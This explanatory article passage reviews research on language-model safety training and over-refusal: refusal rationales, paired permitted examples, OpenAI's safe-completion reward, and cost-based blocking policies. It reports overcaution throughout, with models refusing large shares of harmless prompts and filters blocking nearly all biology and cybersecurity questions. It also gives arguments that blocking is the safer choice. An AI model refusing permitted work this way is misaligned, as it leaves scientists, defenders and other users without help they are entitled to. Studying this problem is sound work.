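Training on rationales alone reduced safety slightly. On AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, models trained this way never complied with more than 4% of requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a similar set, the highest rate was 12%, for Mistral with 512 examples, while no model trained on both parts exceeded 6%. On the four jailbreak-style tests, Llama and Mistral complied with an average of 20% and 15% of requests after training on rationales alone, each one point lower than after training on both parts.

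### Why a stock sentence does harm

A stock refusal fits any request, so it contains no information about what made this one forbidden. A good rationale states the condition that matters. For example, "Getting into someone else's account without permission is illegal" would be a strange reply to a woman who has just written that the account is hers. Winston's program had to work out the condition that mattered by comparing an arch with a near miss.

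Kim and Kim tested this by varying how specific the rationales were. In one version, the rationale was that counterfeiting money is illegal, and in the other, that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. Llama refused 20% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on the specific version and 34% after training on the vague one. Training on the specific version also let slightly more harmful requests through, 4% to 5% compared with 2% to 3%.

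A fixed opening can increase false refusals even when it isn't an apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's false refusals rose from 29% to 56%, almost as high as with a real refusal statement. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one lowered the rate from 61% to 45%. A fixed opening seems to let the model determine how it will respond at the first word, before it has written anything about the request. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) is consistent with this. When a pretrained model's answer began with "I'm sorry", it went on to refuse harmless XSTest prompts as well as harmful ones.

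Kim and Kim also checked which words in the prompt most affected how the answer began. They tested 79 of XSTest's harmless prompts. The model trained on rationales relied on words that carried the meaning of the request in 78 of them. The model trained on both parts relied on such words in seven, on a risky-sounding word such as "kill" in 48, and on words with no bearing on the request in 24.

In a last experiment, they added the refusal statement only to answers whose requests contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. With "shoot" as the chosen word, Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The share of harmless "money" questions it answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four. Some of the damage therefore spreads beyond the chosen word.

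### Training on both halves of a pair

Rationales make each forbidden example more informative. The other remedy is to add the missing permitted examples. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Safety for Whom?* with a category that covers only part of a subject. Their chatbot, built on Qwen3-8B, was supposed to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election.

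After a first round of training on about 40,000 refusals and nothing else, the model refused 84.75% of the manipulation requests, up from 9.47%. On three tests of general harm, its unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training had covered only politics. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%, so the drop in unsafe answers is weak evidence that the training transferred to other kinds of harm.

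López-Ávila and colleagues then used a language model to turn harmful requests into pairs of requests on the same topic, one to refuse and one to answer. They trained one version of a model on a set of refusals and another on a similar set plus 4,986 of the requests to answer, then tested both on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without permitted halves | With 4,986 permitted halves |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests refused | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
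| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) |
| Harmful requests missed | 8.12% (125) | 12.28% (189) |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer permitted requests but missed 64 more harmful ones, which raised the number of misses by half. López-Ávila and colleagues consider this a small drawback. That is fair for political persuasion, but a developer might not accept the same tradeoff for weapons.

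As well as becoming more permissive, the model got much better at telling harmful requests from permitted ones. The gap between its refusal rates for the two grew from 59 percentage points to 84. The test pairs came from the same kind of generator as the training pairs, so a shared style may account for some of the improvement.

How often a model refuses harmless requests also depends on who writes the permitted answers. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 general requests with helpful answers to the training data. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts when those answers came from an outside dataset, but only 5.2% when it trained on its own automatically checked answers to nearly the same requests. With its own answers, it also gave modestly more unsafe responses on the general tests.

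Permitted examples keep avoidance from spreading only if each request is paired with the right answer. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) showed this in a related task, where a model must reject claims that the evidence doesn't support. One copy of the model was trained on claims paired with the correct verdicts, and another on the same claims and verdicts with the pairings scrambled. The model wrongly rejected 8.9% of 281 sound claims before training, 1.1% after training on the correct pairings, and 91.1% after training on the scrambled ones. The scrambled copy also rejected only 5% of bad claims for the right reason, compared with 100% for the other copy. The study was small, covered one family of models and used other models as judges, but the gap is too large to be a judging error.

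### Judging the answer instead of the request

The methods so far all sort requests into two groups, but a request's wording often doesn't show which group it belongs in. In 2025 OpenAI changed its training so that the decision depends mainly on what the answer contains.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opens with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". At least one of those responses must be wrong, because the information is equally useful to an attacker in both cases.

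The new method, *safe completion*, scores each answer during reinforcement learning:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose that, for a harmful request, a full set of instructions scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview with safer alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. If the request is harmless, the full answer gets the highest reward, 0.9.

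To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They preferred the safe-completion model's answer for helpfulness on 53% of prompts and the refusal model's on 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader scored the two models as equally safe and the safe-completion model as about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

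This is good evidence for the method in general, but weaker evidence that it fixes over-refusal. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1 point and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. The largest gain, more than one point, came on malicious prompts, where the model still had to withhold what the user wanted. The gain on harmless prompts was small.

OpenAI's policy still has a boundary, now based on "meaningful facilitation", or whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a procedure. Someone still has to decide how much detail is too much, and two answers that differ by one step can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The request itself also still matters, because the model refuses a user who states an intention to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise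 be allowed.

Moving the boundary has an advantage because a grader can read the whole answer but cannot tell who owns an email account. Yuan and colleagues list requests for ways to regain access to an account among their examples of unclear intent. The locked-out woman would probably get directions to her provider's official recovery page, which are useful to her and of little use to an intruder. But she is no better off than before if she needs a technique that would work equally well on somebody else's account.

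Developers still seem able to reduce both errors at once in later models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses needlessly less often.

### When a miss costs more than a refusal

For some kinds of harm, a developer may reasonably choose to block many harmless requests. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful one through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

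p × M > (1 − p) × B

If allowing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful. This policy is correct even though nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will be harmless.

Anthropic reasoned this way about cybersecurity when it released Fable 5.1. Because the model was more capable, the company chose a wider safety margin and said its filters would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's had at launch. But in the ordinary areas of its usage policy, Anthropic found that the underlying model, Mythos 5, very rarely refused harmless requests.

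When Fable 5's filters block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, argues that users are better off being sent to Opus 5% of the time than having only Opus, because Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable 5 without the filters. The review still calls for reducing the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%.

The reply is that an average of 5% doesn't show who is most affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in one independent index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Biologists and people defending networks could hardly use the stronger model. Blocking a defender can also leave a system open to attack, so B isn't always small.

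The calculation also justifies blocking only requests that have some real chance of being harmful. Refusing to explain how to inflate a balloon prevents no harm, whatever the value of M. Anthropic's later loosening of Fable 5's biology filters suggests that many of the original blocks added little safety.

In the baseline version of *RefusalBench*, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused fewer than 1% of the biology prompts, so someone Claude turned away could ask one of them instead. This weakens the case for refusing anything those models can already answer well, but not the case for caution about abilities that only the strongest models have, which Anthropic's wider margin is meant to protect.

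For abilities like these, a developer can also check who is asking, as Anthropic does by making organizations apply for Mythos.
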